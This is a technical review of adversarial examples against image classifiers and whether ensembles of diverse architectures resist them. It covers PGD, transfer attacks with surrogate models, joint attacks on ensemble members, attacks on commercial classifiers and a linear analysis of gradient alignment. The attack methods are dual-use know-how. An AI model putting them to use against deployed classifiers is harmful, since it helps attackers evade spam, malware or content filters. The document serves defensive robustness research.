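# Ensembles and Architectural Diversity as Defences against Adversarial Inputs

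## Adversarial inputs, ensembles and the argument for diversity

An adversarial input is an input that an attacker has altered, usually within a set limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or forbidden output. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, called its members, into one decision using a fixed rule. Ensembles came into use as a way to improve accuracy. When members make different mistakes, combining their outputs can correct those mistakes, so the ensemble is often more accurate than any of its members. Since at least 2014, researchers have asked whether the same effect could also defend against adversarial inputs, in the hope that no single input will fool enough members at once.

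### Adversarial inputs and the perturbation budget

The best-known image example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They raised or lowered each colour value in a photograph by 0.007 on the scale used by the image-recognition network GoogLeNet. This is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and a person cannot see it. The network's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

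Spam is an older example that uses text. A spammer can pad an advertisement with innocuous words, or misspell the words that a filter counts against it, so that the message stays readable but the filter may classify it as legitimate. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one learning filter could automatically find which words to add to an email to get it past another.

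The perturbation is δ = x′ − x, where x is the original input and x′ is the altered one. The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum size of δ that the attacker may use, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm, max|δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single number in the input, so a budget in this norm lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm, √(Σδᵢ²), is the straight-line distance between x and x′, so a budget in this norm lets the attacker make a large change in one place and none in another.

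The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can disagree about which of two changes to an image is larger. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Researchers often set the ℓ∞ budget at ε = 8 on the usual 0–255 scale, which is about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 numbers by that amount produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. If a single number changes from 0 to 1 instead, the ℓ2 distance is only 1, but the ℓ∞ distance is about thirty times the budget. A claim of robustness therefore means little without both the norm and the budget.

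### How an attacker finds one

Most attacks use the same calculus as training. Training computes how the loss, a measure of the model's error on an example, changes with each parameter, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, which is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each pixel, then adjusts the pixels to increase the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step, adding ε to each pixel whose increase raised the loss and subtracting ε from the others. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that this one-step attack was designed for speed and that several smaller steps work better.

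Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard many-step version. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value (this is the projection), and keep all values within the legal range.
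5. Return to step 2, for anything from a handful of rounds to a thousand, and restart from other random points if the attack fails.

A second family of attacks searches for the smallest change that works, instead of fixing a budget in advance. These attacks minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c·L, where L is now a penalty that falls as the model moves towards the wrong answer, and c sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack requires a particular one.

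The search also serves the defender. In adversarial training the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels of the altered inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation over the model's parameters θ. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 and seven PGD steps of size 2 for each training input, their network classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, against 95.2% for an ordinarily trained network. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. It was 56.1% when measured with the one-step attack, 50.0% with seven steps of PGD and 45.8%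 with twenty. Any such figure is an upper estimate, since a better search may find adversarial inputs that the earlier one missed.

All these attacks were white-box, meaning that the attacker knew all the model's parameters. A black-box attacker does not know them, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) distinguishes two such cases. If the attacker can query the target, they can use its answers to train a surrogate model, choosing the queries that best reveal the target's decision boundary. If the attacker cannot query the target, they have to make the adversarial input on another model and rely on transfer, which occurs when an input made for one model also succeeds against another. Transfer rates range from a few per cent to almost 100%.

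Whether an attacker knows the defence is a separate question from whether they know the model's parameters. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a static attacker, who runs existing methods without regard to any defence, from an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. The distinction matters for ensembles because attacking one member is a different problem from attacking the whole group.

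### Aggregation rules and kinds of diversity

Suppose three members of an ensemble classify a picture of a panda. The first two give "panda" a probability of 55% and "gibbon" 45%. An attacker has fooled the third, which gives "gibbon" 95%. The ensemble's decision depends on the aggregation rule.

- Averaging adds up the members' probabilities and picks the largest total. Here the average for "gibbon" is about 62%, so one confident victim overrules two hesitant members.
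- Majority vote counts each member's top answer once. "Panda" wins by two to one.
- Rejection on disagreement returns an answer only when the members agree closely enough, and here the system declines to answer.

Feature squeezing, one of the defences that He and colleagues studied, is one form of rejection. It runs a single classifier on the original picture and on simplified copies, and flags the input if any two of the probability vectors are too far apart. Some systems combine members without a vote. A multimodal language model, for instance, may process a picture with several vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into numerical features. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in every combination tested, the least robust encoder limited the robustness of the whole. Under a weighted rule, a component that assigns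 the weights without regard to robustness may favour the members that an attacker fools most easily, as *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) describes.

Designers have made the members of an ensemble differ in several ways. The easiest is to vary only the initialisation, meaning the random numbers that set each member's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Members can also learn from different training data. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) gives each classifier only a subset of the input's features. A deeper change is to give members different architectures. To detect spam and fake reviews, researchers have combined convolutional networks, which respond to short patterns of neighbouring words, with two kinds of recurrent network, which read a text in sequence.

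Changing the training objective can make ensemble members differ. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a method that adds a term for the cosine similarity of the members' input gradients to their loss. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training the members to lower it increases the difference between the directions in which an attacker would change the input to fool each one. Preprocessing can also make members differ without changing the classifier's design. In *ATHENA* (2020), each member applies its own transformation to the image before classifying it, both in training and in use.

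These differences say how the designer built the members. Whether the members then fail on different inputs is something to measure.

### The argument, with numbers

Let three members each err on 10% of inputs, and let their errors be independent, so that knowing that one has failed reveals nothing about the others. A majority fails when exactly two members err or when all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

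If three members each err independently on 10% of inputs, their majority is wrong on 2.8%. With five such members the figure falls to about 0.9%, and with seven to about 0.3%. Three members are all wrong on only 0.1% of inputs, but a system that requires them to agree would decline to answer on 27%.

The case for ensembles as a defence applies this reasoning to attacked inputs. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* argues that an attacker must deceive a majority of the members, which is much harder than deceiving one. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* likewise argues that an attacker must get past several independently trained decision boundaries. The most formal version is in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), where the Rashomon set is the collection of models that perform almost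 equally well on a task. One of its theorems assumes that members fail independently on an attacked input, and concludes that the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. A companion theorem allows weak correlation between the failures.

The theorem is sound, but it assumes that the members' errors are statistically independent. Training models independently does not guarantee this, especially when they share data or components. Even with independent errors, voting helps only while each member errs on fewer than half of the inputs. If an attack made each of three members err independently on 90% of inputs, the majority would err on 97.2%.

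### What an attacker does to the calculation

The figure of 2.8% describes inputs that arrive at random, and an attacker's inputs do not. Starting from one correctly classified picture, the attacker may choose any picture within ε of it, and needs only one on which two of the three members err. A test set of ordinary inputs measures

P[ at least two of f₁(x), f₂(x), f₃(x) are wrong ]

whereas security depends on

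P[ some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε makes at least two of f₁(x + δ), f₂(x + δ), f₃(x + δ) wrong ]

The second expression contains a search, so joint errors could be too rare to appear in any test set while every picture in the test set still has one within reach. Error rates on ordinary inputs therefore do not bound the failure rate under attack, no matter how low those rates are or how independent the errors are.

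Goodfellow and colleagues ran an early test of this on the MNIST handwritten digits. They trained twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds and attacked them with the one-step method at ε = 0.25, a large perturbation for pixel values between 0 and 1. A single network of this type misclassifies about 1% of unaltered digits and 89.4% of attacked ones. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of inputs designed to fool all twelve networks and 87.9% of those designed to fool just one member, so it was no safer than a single network. Changing the seed is the mildest form of diversity, however, and the result doesn't show whether stronger forms would help.

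What a majority vote needs is that, within the budget around each input, the regions where the members err do not overlap enough to produce a wrong majority. If that held, an attacker could break every member separately and still not break the ensemble. To find out whether it holds, someone has to look for the overlap, and the natural tool is an objective that covers all the members together:

minimise over x′: ‖x′ − x‖₂² + Σⱼ λⱼ · L(fⱼ(x′), t)

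The first term keeps the distortion small. In the second, t is the wrong label that the attacker wants, L(fⱼ(x′), t) is small when member j predicts t, and the weight λⱼ sets how much the search prioritises fooling that member. He and colleagues used this form with one weight for all members, against an ensemble that treats unanimity as a sign of a genuine input. Under such a rule the attacker has to bring the members to the same wrong answer, since different wrong answers would count as disagreement. When the distortion has a fixed limit, the attacker drops the distortion term and runs PGD on the members' combined loss. Each step requires one gradient per member, so the attacker's computation grows in proportion to the size of the ensemble, as does the defender's for every input it handles.

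A similar attack uses the loss of the averaged output instead of the sum of the losses. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, averaged the members' probabilities with weights that add up to 1 to make inputs that would also fool a model outside the group. Some of their images failed to make every member predict the target label, which they attributed to an objective that depends on the average and not on any particular member. This is a weakness against an ensemble that requires unanimity, but it hardly matters against one that averages outputs, and the attack may also be sufficient against a majority vote. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked a voting ensemble of three networks that differed in numerical precision. They ran 100 steps of PGD against the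 plain average of the three outputs, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5% at ε = 0.031.

The joint objective also allows a fair test of whether diversity helps. If a step that fools one member tends to make another classify correctly, the search will need a larger distortion than any single member requires, or will fail within the budget. The size of that difference measures the protection that the ensemble adds, which attacks on the separate members alone cannot show. By Tramèr and colleagues' count, the share of new defences that came with some adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Many of those evaluations were still too weak. The team chose thirteen published defences, three of them ensembles, and its attacks reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below the claimed figure.

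## How often an attack on one image model works on another

An attacker who does not know the parameters of an ensemble's members cannot run a joint search over those members, but can train or download other models, make adversarial inputs on those, and submit the results to the ensemble. Whether this works depends on transfer, meaning how often inputs made to fool one model also fool another. Researchers have measured transfer for image classifiers since 2013.

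### Measuring transfer

The experimenter makes an adversarial version of each test image on a surrogate, shows it to a target and counts the target's mistakes. Repeating this for every ordered pair of models gives a table with one row per surrogate and one column per target. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, define the entry for surrogate i and target j as

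t(i, j) = (number of images k for which fⱼ(x′ₖ) ≠ yₖ) / m

where x′ₖ is the version of image k made on surrogate i, yₖ is the correct label, and m is the number of images. The table need not be symmetric. Attacks may pass from one model to another far more often than they pass back.

In this definition the m images are ones that both models classify correctly before the attack. Without that restriction, the target's ordinary mistakes count as successful attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, counts every misclassified image as a success. In its results, a basic multi-step attack made on the convolutional network ResNet-50 succeeds on 7.5% of images against an ordinary vision transformer and on 39.7% against an adversarially trained network. The adversarially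 trained network probably misclassifies a large share of these images with no attack at all, since adversarial training is unlikely to have made it five times easier to fool than the transformer.

The perturbation budget can change the result just as much. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained two small networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST digits. They searched for the smallest change that fooled the first network, a root-mean-square distortion of 0.062 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the resulting images, against 2.1% of unaltered ones. When the team scaled the same perturbations up to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%. Random noise of that size produced an error rate of only 2.7%, so the effect depended on the direction of the change as well as its size.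 An attack that stops as soon as the surrogate errs will therefore understate transfer, because it leaves the image just past the surrogate's decision boundary.

A weak attack also makes a target look safer than it is. Mahmood and colleagues therefore ran three attacks on every pair of models and kept the highest rate. Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks transfer less well than older ones, and they attribute this to comparisons that left out the relevant competing attacks. They also warn against testing images as floating-point numbers, since an attacker usually has to save a picture in a standard format, which rounds the perturbation. The choice of downloaded weights also matters, because recent ResNet weights in a popular software library are more robust than earlier ones.

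### The first tables

The digit experiments already suggested that training data might matter as much as design. At the larger distortion, Szegedy and colleagues found that when two networks had different layer sizes but were trained on the same half of the data, attacks made on one fooled the other on 96% of images in one direction and 98% in the other. Between networks trained on different halves, the rates were lower but still ranged from 22% to 50%.

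The models above were all neural networks. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) compared five kinds of learner on MNIST: a deep network, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image from the most similar training examples. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the images made to fool logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The deep network was the hardest to fool, with rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which model the images were made to fool.

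The team then let the five learners vote. This ensemble is unusually diverse, yet images made to fool logistic regression alone fooled it 44.14% of the time. The decision tree row of the table deserves less weight than the rest, because the attack on the tree made changes about a tenth as large as the others. The low transfer from trees may simply reflect those smaller changes.

Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing their internal workings. They trained a logistic-regression surrogate on the answers to 800 queries. The adversarial inputs they made using it fooled the Amazon classifier 96.19% of the time and the Google classifier 88.94% of the time.

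Liu and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to test whether attacks on one model work on another. They took five convolutional networks (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 images that all five classified correctly. Untargeted attacks on one network fooled another on 61% to 95% of images. The ResNets were not especially vulnerable to attacks made on each other. Attack images made on VGG-16 fooled the shallowest ResNet slightly more often than those made on the two deeper ResNets did.

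Targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong label, transferred far less often. They always produced that label on the surrogate, but another network gave the same label on only 0% to 4% of images. Larger distortions did not raise that rate.

Attacking four networks at once, using the averaged probabilities described earlier, did help. When the resulting images were tested on the fifth network, it assigned the target label to 11% to 46% of them. The distortion was also larger, about 30 on the 0–255 scale against 23 for a single surrogate, so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of using four networks. The untargeted attack doesn't have this problem. With a distortion of only about 17, images made on four networks fooled the fifth at least 94% of the time.

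The same team submitted its targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing the service's models or training data. In the researchers' subjective judgement, 57% of the images made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on four networks received labels unrelated to their true content. Clarifai gave a label close to the intended one for 2% of the VGG-16 images and 18% of the four-network images.

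### Transformers and convolutional networks

All five of those ImageNet networks were convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into patches and uses self-attention to combine information from all of them. Transformers therefore seemed a good test of whether a different architecture could stop attacks from transferring between models.

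Mahmood and colleagues compared four vision transformers, two ordinary ResNets and two Big Transfer models, or BiTs. A BiT is a large convolutional network trained first on a very large image collection and then on the task at hand. The transformers were trained in the same two stages. The two strongest white-box attacks reduced each model on its own to 0% robust accuracy. The table below gives transfer rates for one model of each type on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. On the diagonal, the surrogate is a separately trained copy of the target.

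| Attack made on | Fools transformer (ViT-L-16) | Fools BiT (R101x3) | Fools ResNet-164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (ViT-L-16) | 89.6% | 44.7% | 14.8% |
| BiT (R101x3) | 13.7% | 100.0% | 9.3% |
| ResNet-164 | 5.0% | 11.2% | 85.7% |

Retraining the same architecture offers almost no protection, while changing the architecture sharply reduces transfer. Attacks transfer less often between the BiT and the ResNet, which are both convolutional, than from the transformer to the BiT, so transfer does not depend simply on whether both models use convolution. Shared pre-training is one possible reason.

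On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 0.062, attack transfer followed model family less closely. Images made on ResNet-50 fooled the smaller BiT 55.3% of the time, but images made on the larger BiT fooled it only 28.0% of the time. Images made on either of two transformers of different depth fooled the other about 90% of the time. The rates fell to 64.5% and 43.4% between the deeper transformer and a version of it that takes larger images. A designer who picks ensemble members by family alone may therefore get more or less diversity than expected.

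The team presented an optimistic estimate of robustness based on low transfer in order to refute it. The estimate assumes a defence that holds one transformer and one BiT and picks one at random to answer each query. On ImageNet, an attack on the transformer fools it every time and fools the BiT 26.3% of the time. The average success rate is (100 + 26.3) / 2, or about 63%, which would raise robust accuracy from zero to almost 37%.

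The calculation holds only if the attacker ignores the second member. The team's own attack, the Self-Attention Gradient Attack, takes repeated steps in the direction

sign( α₁ · ∇L₁ + α₂ · φ ⊙ ∇L₂ )

where L₁ is the loss of the convolutional member and L₂ that of the transformer. The weights α₁ and α₂ balance the two. The map φ records how strongly the transformer attends to each part of the picture, and ⊙ multiplies it into the gradient pixel by pixel. With full knowledge of both members, this attack succeeded 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and 91.8% on ImageNet. Since each member answers half of the queries, an average of 91.8% is possible only if about 84% of the images or more fooled both. Inputs that defeat both architectures were there all along, and attacks on one member had rarely landed on them.

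The same pair did much better against a black-box attacker. In one test, the attacker could send 10,000 queries per image and saw only the returned labels. Compared with a single model, the pair raised robust accuracy by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. Some of that gain may come from the random choice of member, since inconsistent labels make an attack that learns from them less effective.

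In a second test, the attacker had all of the CIFAR-10 training images, the defence's label for each, and a surrogate transformer with the same pre-training as the members. The pair kept 57% robust accuracy, 26.2 percentage points more than a single model. Convolutional surrogates produced less effective attacks than the transformer, which fits the asymmetry in the table. The pair classified 98.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the defence barely reduced accuracy in ordinary use.

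### What stronger attacks do to the same barrier

The attacks in that study were crude by later standards. Wang and colleagues compared old and new attacks under the same conditions, using 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures and a perturbation budget of 16/255, practically the same as the 0.062 in the earlier ImageNet tests. Four of their untargeted attacks, all made on ResNet-50 alone, show how much transfer depends on the attack method. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional, and ViT and Swin are transformers.

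| Attack made on ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic multi-step attack (I-FGSM) | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| With momentum (MI-FGSM) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Seeking flat regions (MEF) | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| Random operations and perturbations (OPS) | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

A plain search overfits its surrogate, much as a model can overfit its training set. Three attacks address this problem. The momentum attack carries part of each step's direction into the next, which keeps it from following every quirk of the surrogate. MEF looks for images whose whole neighbourhood has a high loss, on the theory that such images will still work if the decision boundary shifts slightly. OPS applies random transformations and perturbations while it computes its gradients.

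The basic attack fooled VGG-16 almost five times as often as ViT, but with OPS the two models' rates were eight points apart. The low figures in earlier tables therefore reflect how weak the attacks were at the time as well as how robust the models were. Many newer methods require a lot of computation because they need several gradients for every step, but the attacker does that work on their own hardware and sends the target nothing until the image is finished.

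Attacks lose even less of their success when they transfer from a transformer to convolutional networks. Among attacks that modify the surrogate or the way gradients pass through it, the best one on ResNet-50 had an average success rate of 97% against the three other convolutional networks and 82% against four transformers. The best one on ViT averaged 84% against four convolutional networks and 86% against three other transformers, so changing family made hardly any difference. An attacker who has to guess the target's architecture may do well to use a transformer as the surrogate.

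### Attackers use diversity too

Defenders combine models so that no single input fools them all. Attackers combine surrogate models to find an input that does, hoping it will also fool a model they have never seen. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse this attack theoretically in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*. They treat the unknown target as a random draw from a distribution of models and write L(x) for its expected loss on input x. The best possible adversarial input, x⋆, maximises L within the budget. The transferability error of any other input x is the shortfall, L(x⋆) − L(x).

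For a squared loss, the shortfall splits into three parts. Let f(x) be the output of a randomly drawn model, f̄(x) the average output over the distribution, and y the correct label. The expected squared error is the squared error of the average plus the variance, so

L(x) = (f̄(x) − y)² + Var f(x)

and therefore

transferability error = L(x⋆) − (f̄(x) − y)² − Var f(x)

The first term does not depend on which input the attacker finds. The second, which the team calls vulnerability, is the loss of the average model. The third, diversity, is how much the models disagree about the input. The error falls as either vulnerability or diversity rises.

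Maximising disagreement between the models can weaken the attack, because raising diversity can lower vulnerability. Suppose outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the correct label is 1. If every model outputs −1, vulnerability is 4 and diversity is 0, for a total loss of 4. If half of the models output −1 and half output 1, vulnerability and diversity are 1 each, for a total loss of 2. Diversity is at its highest in the second case, but the total loss is half as large. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* acknowledges this trade-off and compares it to the one between bias and variance in statistics.

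The practical advice comes from a separate result. An attacker can compute only the average loss over their own surrogates, and the transferability error is at most twice the largest gap between that average and L. The team's bound on this gap tightens as the attacker adds surrogates, makes them less dependent on one another, and uses simpler ones if the attack is overfitting. The team reports that experiments with 54 models support the theory. The basic theorem assumes that the parameters of the surrogates and the target come from the same distribution. An extension covers targets from a different distribution, which is the case that matters to a defender who chooses an unusual architecture.

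Adding surrogates raised the attack's success rate in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the momentum attack fooled ViT on 14.5% of images and Swin on 28.1%. With three more convolutional networks and plain averaging, it fooled ViT on 32.2% and Swin on 65.3%. The rate more than doubled for all four transformers in the test, even though none of the surrogates was a transformer.

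The best way to combine the surrogates is less clear. In *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier methods waste the differences between the perturbations each model would produce. Their method, SMER, has the surrogates perturb the image individually in small random batches and uses reinforcement learning to adjust each surrogate's weight to raise the loss. They report that SMER significantly outperforms recent ensemble attacks, especially when transferring between different architectures.

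The benchmark did not reproduce that margin. With the same four surrogates, SMER averaged 65.3% over all the targets and plain averaging 66.8%, and the two scored nearly the same on most of the transformers. Wang and colleagues conclude that adaptive methods beat equal weighting, but only one of the four methods they cite scored above plain averaging, by 0.3 points. The highest-scoring method fine-tunes its surrogates and samples many variants of their weights. It averaged 74.1% and fooled ViT on 53.7% of images. Variety within each architecture seems to have helped the attacker more than adaptive weighting of four fixed models.

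### Architecture as a barrier, by knowledge and by goal

Different architectures only slightly hinder an attacker who has full knowledge of the members. The white-box attack on the transformer and BiT pair needed one more gradient per step and some tuning of the weights. It succeeded most often on ImageNet, where transfer from the transformer to the BiT was lower than on either of the smaller test sets. The ImageNet budget was twice as large, so the high success rate may be unrelated to the low transfer, but low transfer clearly did not mean that a joint attack would fail.

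Without that knowledge, the attacker depends on the quality of the attack and the choice of surrogates. The OPS figures allow a rough test of majority voting by an ensemble of VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ViT. These models withstood the attack on 1.2%, 1.3% and 9.4% of images, which adds up to 11.9%. A correct majority needs at least two correct answers on the same image, so it can occur on at most half that total, or about 6% of images. An attacker with only a copy of ResNet-50 would therefore have prevented a correct majority on at least 94% of images, however correlated the three models were. Under the basic attack, the same ensemble would have kept a correct majority on at least 69%. At this budget, mixing architectures helps mainly when the attacker uses an old method.

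How often an attack transfers still depends on the attacker's goal. An ensemble that rejects an input when its members disagree forces the attacker to obtain the same wrong label from all of them. That looked very hard in 2016, when targeted attacks almost never transferred, but it has become easier. One attack in the 2026 benchmark, L2T, learns which image transformations to apply at each step. Using only ResNet-50 as a surrogate, it obtained the chosen label on 80.5% of images with VGG-16, 79.4% with Inception-v3 and 41.5% with ViT. All three could have agreed on the attacker's label for at most 41.5% of images, so a unanimity rule would have stopped more than half of these attempts. Simpler methods still fail almost completely. Averaging over several surrogates, which works well for untargeted attacks, produced the chosen label on fewer than 1% of images with any of the four transformers.

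That remaining protection depends on there being many possible wrong labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain (2020)* points out that most classifiers in computer security have only two classes, such as malicious and harmless. For these classifiers, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, and any two ensemble members that misclassify an input give it the same wrong label.

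## Why different models fail on the same inputs

Models with different designs often fail on the same inputs, and tables of transfer rates do not explain why. An ensemble of linear models is the simplest case to analyse. The smallest input change that fools the whole ensemble depends only on the members' margins and gradients, so a little algebra shows how much protection a given amount of difference between members can provide.

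### The cost of fooling several linear models

Let each of an ensemble's k members score an input as fⱼ(x) = wⱼ·x + bⱼ, where a positive score means a correct answer. Suppose every gradient wⱼ has ℓ2 length 1 and every member gives a particular input the same positive score m, called its margin. An attacker who moves that input a distance m against one member's gradient brings that member to its decision boundary, and moving it any further in that direction fools the member.

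Now let every pair of gradients have cosine similarity ρ. The average score has gradient w̄ = (w₁ + … + wₖ)/k. Its squared length contains k terms equal to 1 and k(k − 1) cross terms equal to ρ:

‖w̄‖₂² = (k + k(k − 1)ρ) / k² = (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

The smallest ℓ2 change that defeats the average is the margin divided by the length of this gradient:

m / ‖w̄‖₂ = m √( k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) )

When ρ = 0, an attacker must move an input three times as far to fool an ensemble of nine members as to fool a single member. When ρ is positive, that distance cannot exceed m/√ρ, however many members the designer adds.

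| Cosine between members | 3 members | 10 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73m | 3.16m | no limit |
| 0.25 | 1.41m | 1.75m | 2m |
| 0.5 | 1.22m | 1.35m | 1.41m |
| 1 | m | m | m |

The change that defeats the average lowers every member's score by exactly m, so in this symmetrical case an attacker needs a change of the same size to defeat a rule that requires unanimity. A majority vote takes a smaller change to defeat, because the attacker needs to fool only five of the nine members. With k = 5 and ρ = 0, the formula gives 2.24m instead of 3m.

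The example also shows how a joint attack can succeed where a transferred one fails. An attacker who knows one member and moves along its gradient lowers another member's score by only ρ per unit of distance. With ρ = 0.25, the attacker must move 4m to fool the second member, and with ρ = 0 this attack never fools it. Yet a joint attack on two members with ρ = 0 needs to move only 1.41m. Something similar may explain why attacks on the transformer seldom fooled the BiT on ImageNet, while an attack on both together usually succeeded.

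All of this assumes an ℓ2 budget. Suppose instead that the budget is ℓ∞ and that each member reads a separate set of pixels. The gradients have no pixel in common, so ρ is still 0. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel by ε, which lowers a linear score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If each ‖wⱼ‖₁ is 1, a single member fails at ε = m. Averaging divides each member's weights by k, but the ensemble reads k sets of pixels, so its absolute weights still add up to 1 and it also fails at ε = m. The extra members add no protection, because the attacker can change every pixel by ε however many pixels there are.

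Having members rely on separate pixels helps far more under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes. If nine members use separate pixels and each has a largest weight of 1, the largest weight in their average is 1/9, so an attacker needs a total change of 9m to shift the average score by m.

An ensemble gains robustness under ℓ∞ only if its members give some of the same pixels weights of opposite sign. For example, two members might give every pixel a weight of the same size, with matching signs on half of the pixels and opposite signs on the rest. Averaging cancels the opposite weights, so the attacker needs a perturbation of size 2m. The cosine between the members' weights is 0, but it was also 0 for the members that used separate pixels and gained nothing. A low cosine is therefore not evidence of protection against the ℓ∞ attacks used in most image experiments.

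### Gradient alignment in trained models

Neural networks are not linear, but over a small enough change their loss is nearly so. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, use this approximation to derive how much damage a transferred attack does. Write ∇ℓ̂ for the surrogate's input gradient and ∇ℓ for the target's. The best ℓ2 change against the surrogate has length ε and points along ∇ℓ̂, so it raises the target's loss by about

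ε · ‖∇ℓ‖₂ · cos(∇ℓ̂, ∇ℓ)

A white-box attack on the target would have a cosine of 1, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box damage that the transferred attack achieves. Gradient alignment measures this fraction. The size of the target's gradient also matters, because a target with a large gradient is easier to damage whatever surrogate the attacker uses.

The team adds a factor that the formula leaves out, which is how much the surrogate's loss varies with the sample of data used to train it. If the loss surface changes greatly from one sample to the next, an attack can climb to a local peak that exists only on the surrogate.

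The experiments used small models that told handwritten 8s from 9s. The team trained targets on 5,900 images and surrogates on 5,900 others, and repeated everything ten times. For each learning algorithm, it compared a complex version with a simpler, more strongly regularised one of similar accuracy (regularisation penalises complicated solutions during training). The simpler versions had smaller input gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. As surrogates, they also produced attacks that transferred better on average, even with only a fifth of the surrogate training data, so heavy regularisation can help attackers as well as defenders.

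Alignment predicted transfer well. Model pairs with a higher cosine produced more similar perturbations, and their transferred attacks came closer to the error rate of a white-box attack. The measurement needs gradients but no attack, so a designer can check a planned ensemble with little computation. However, the team measured alignment on unaltered images, and a many-step attack on a deep network may move an image well beyond the region where the linear approximation holds.

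Random forests are a practical example of the dependence on the norm. A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees, each of which tests a few features at a time. On the digits, small ℓ2 attacks created against other models easily fooled forests of 30 trees. One tree checked whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An ℓ2 attack changes almost every pixel slightly, so it is likely to cross some threshold on every path through the trees.

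Forests did much better on DREBIN, a collection of Android applications, each represented by features it either has or lacks. The attacker could add at most 30 features to an application, which is an ℓ1 budget. Demontis and colleagues explain that so few changes are unlikely to affect all the trees. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the norm, because the data and the permitted changes also differed, but the result is in the direction expected from the linear example.

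### An exact result for linear models

For linear classifiers the approximation becomes exact. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* proves this for models that perform almost equally well on the same data. Let ŵ be the weights of the best model, and let an attacker with ℓ2 budget η shift every input to do that model the most harm. For any other model w, the loss on the attacked data is

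(1/n) Σᵢ φ( yᵢ w·xᵢ − η ‖w‖₂ cos(w, ŵ) )

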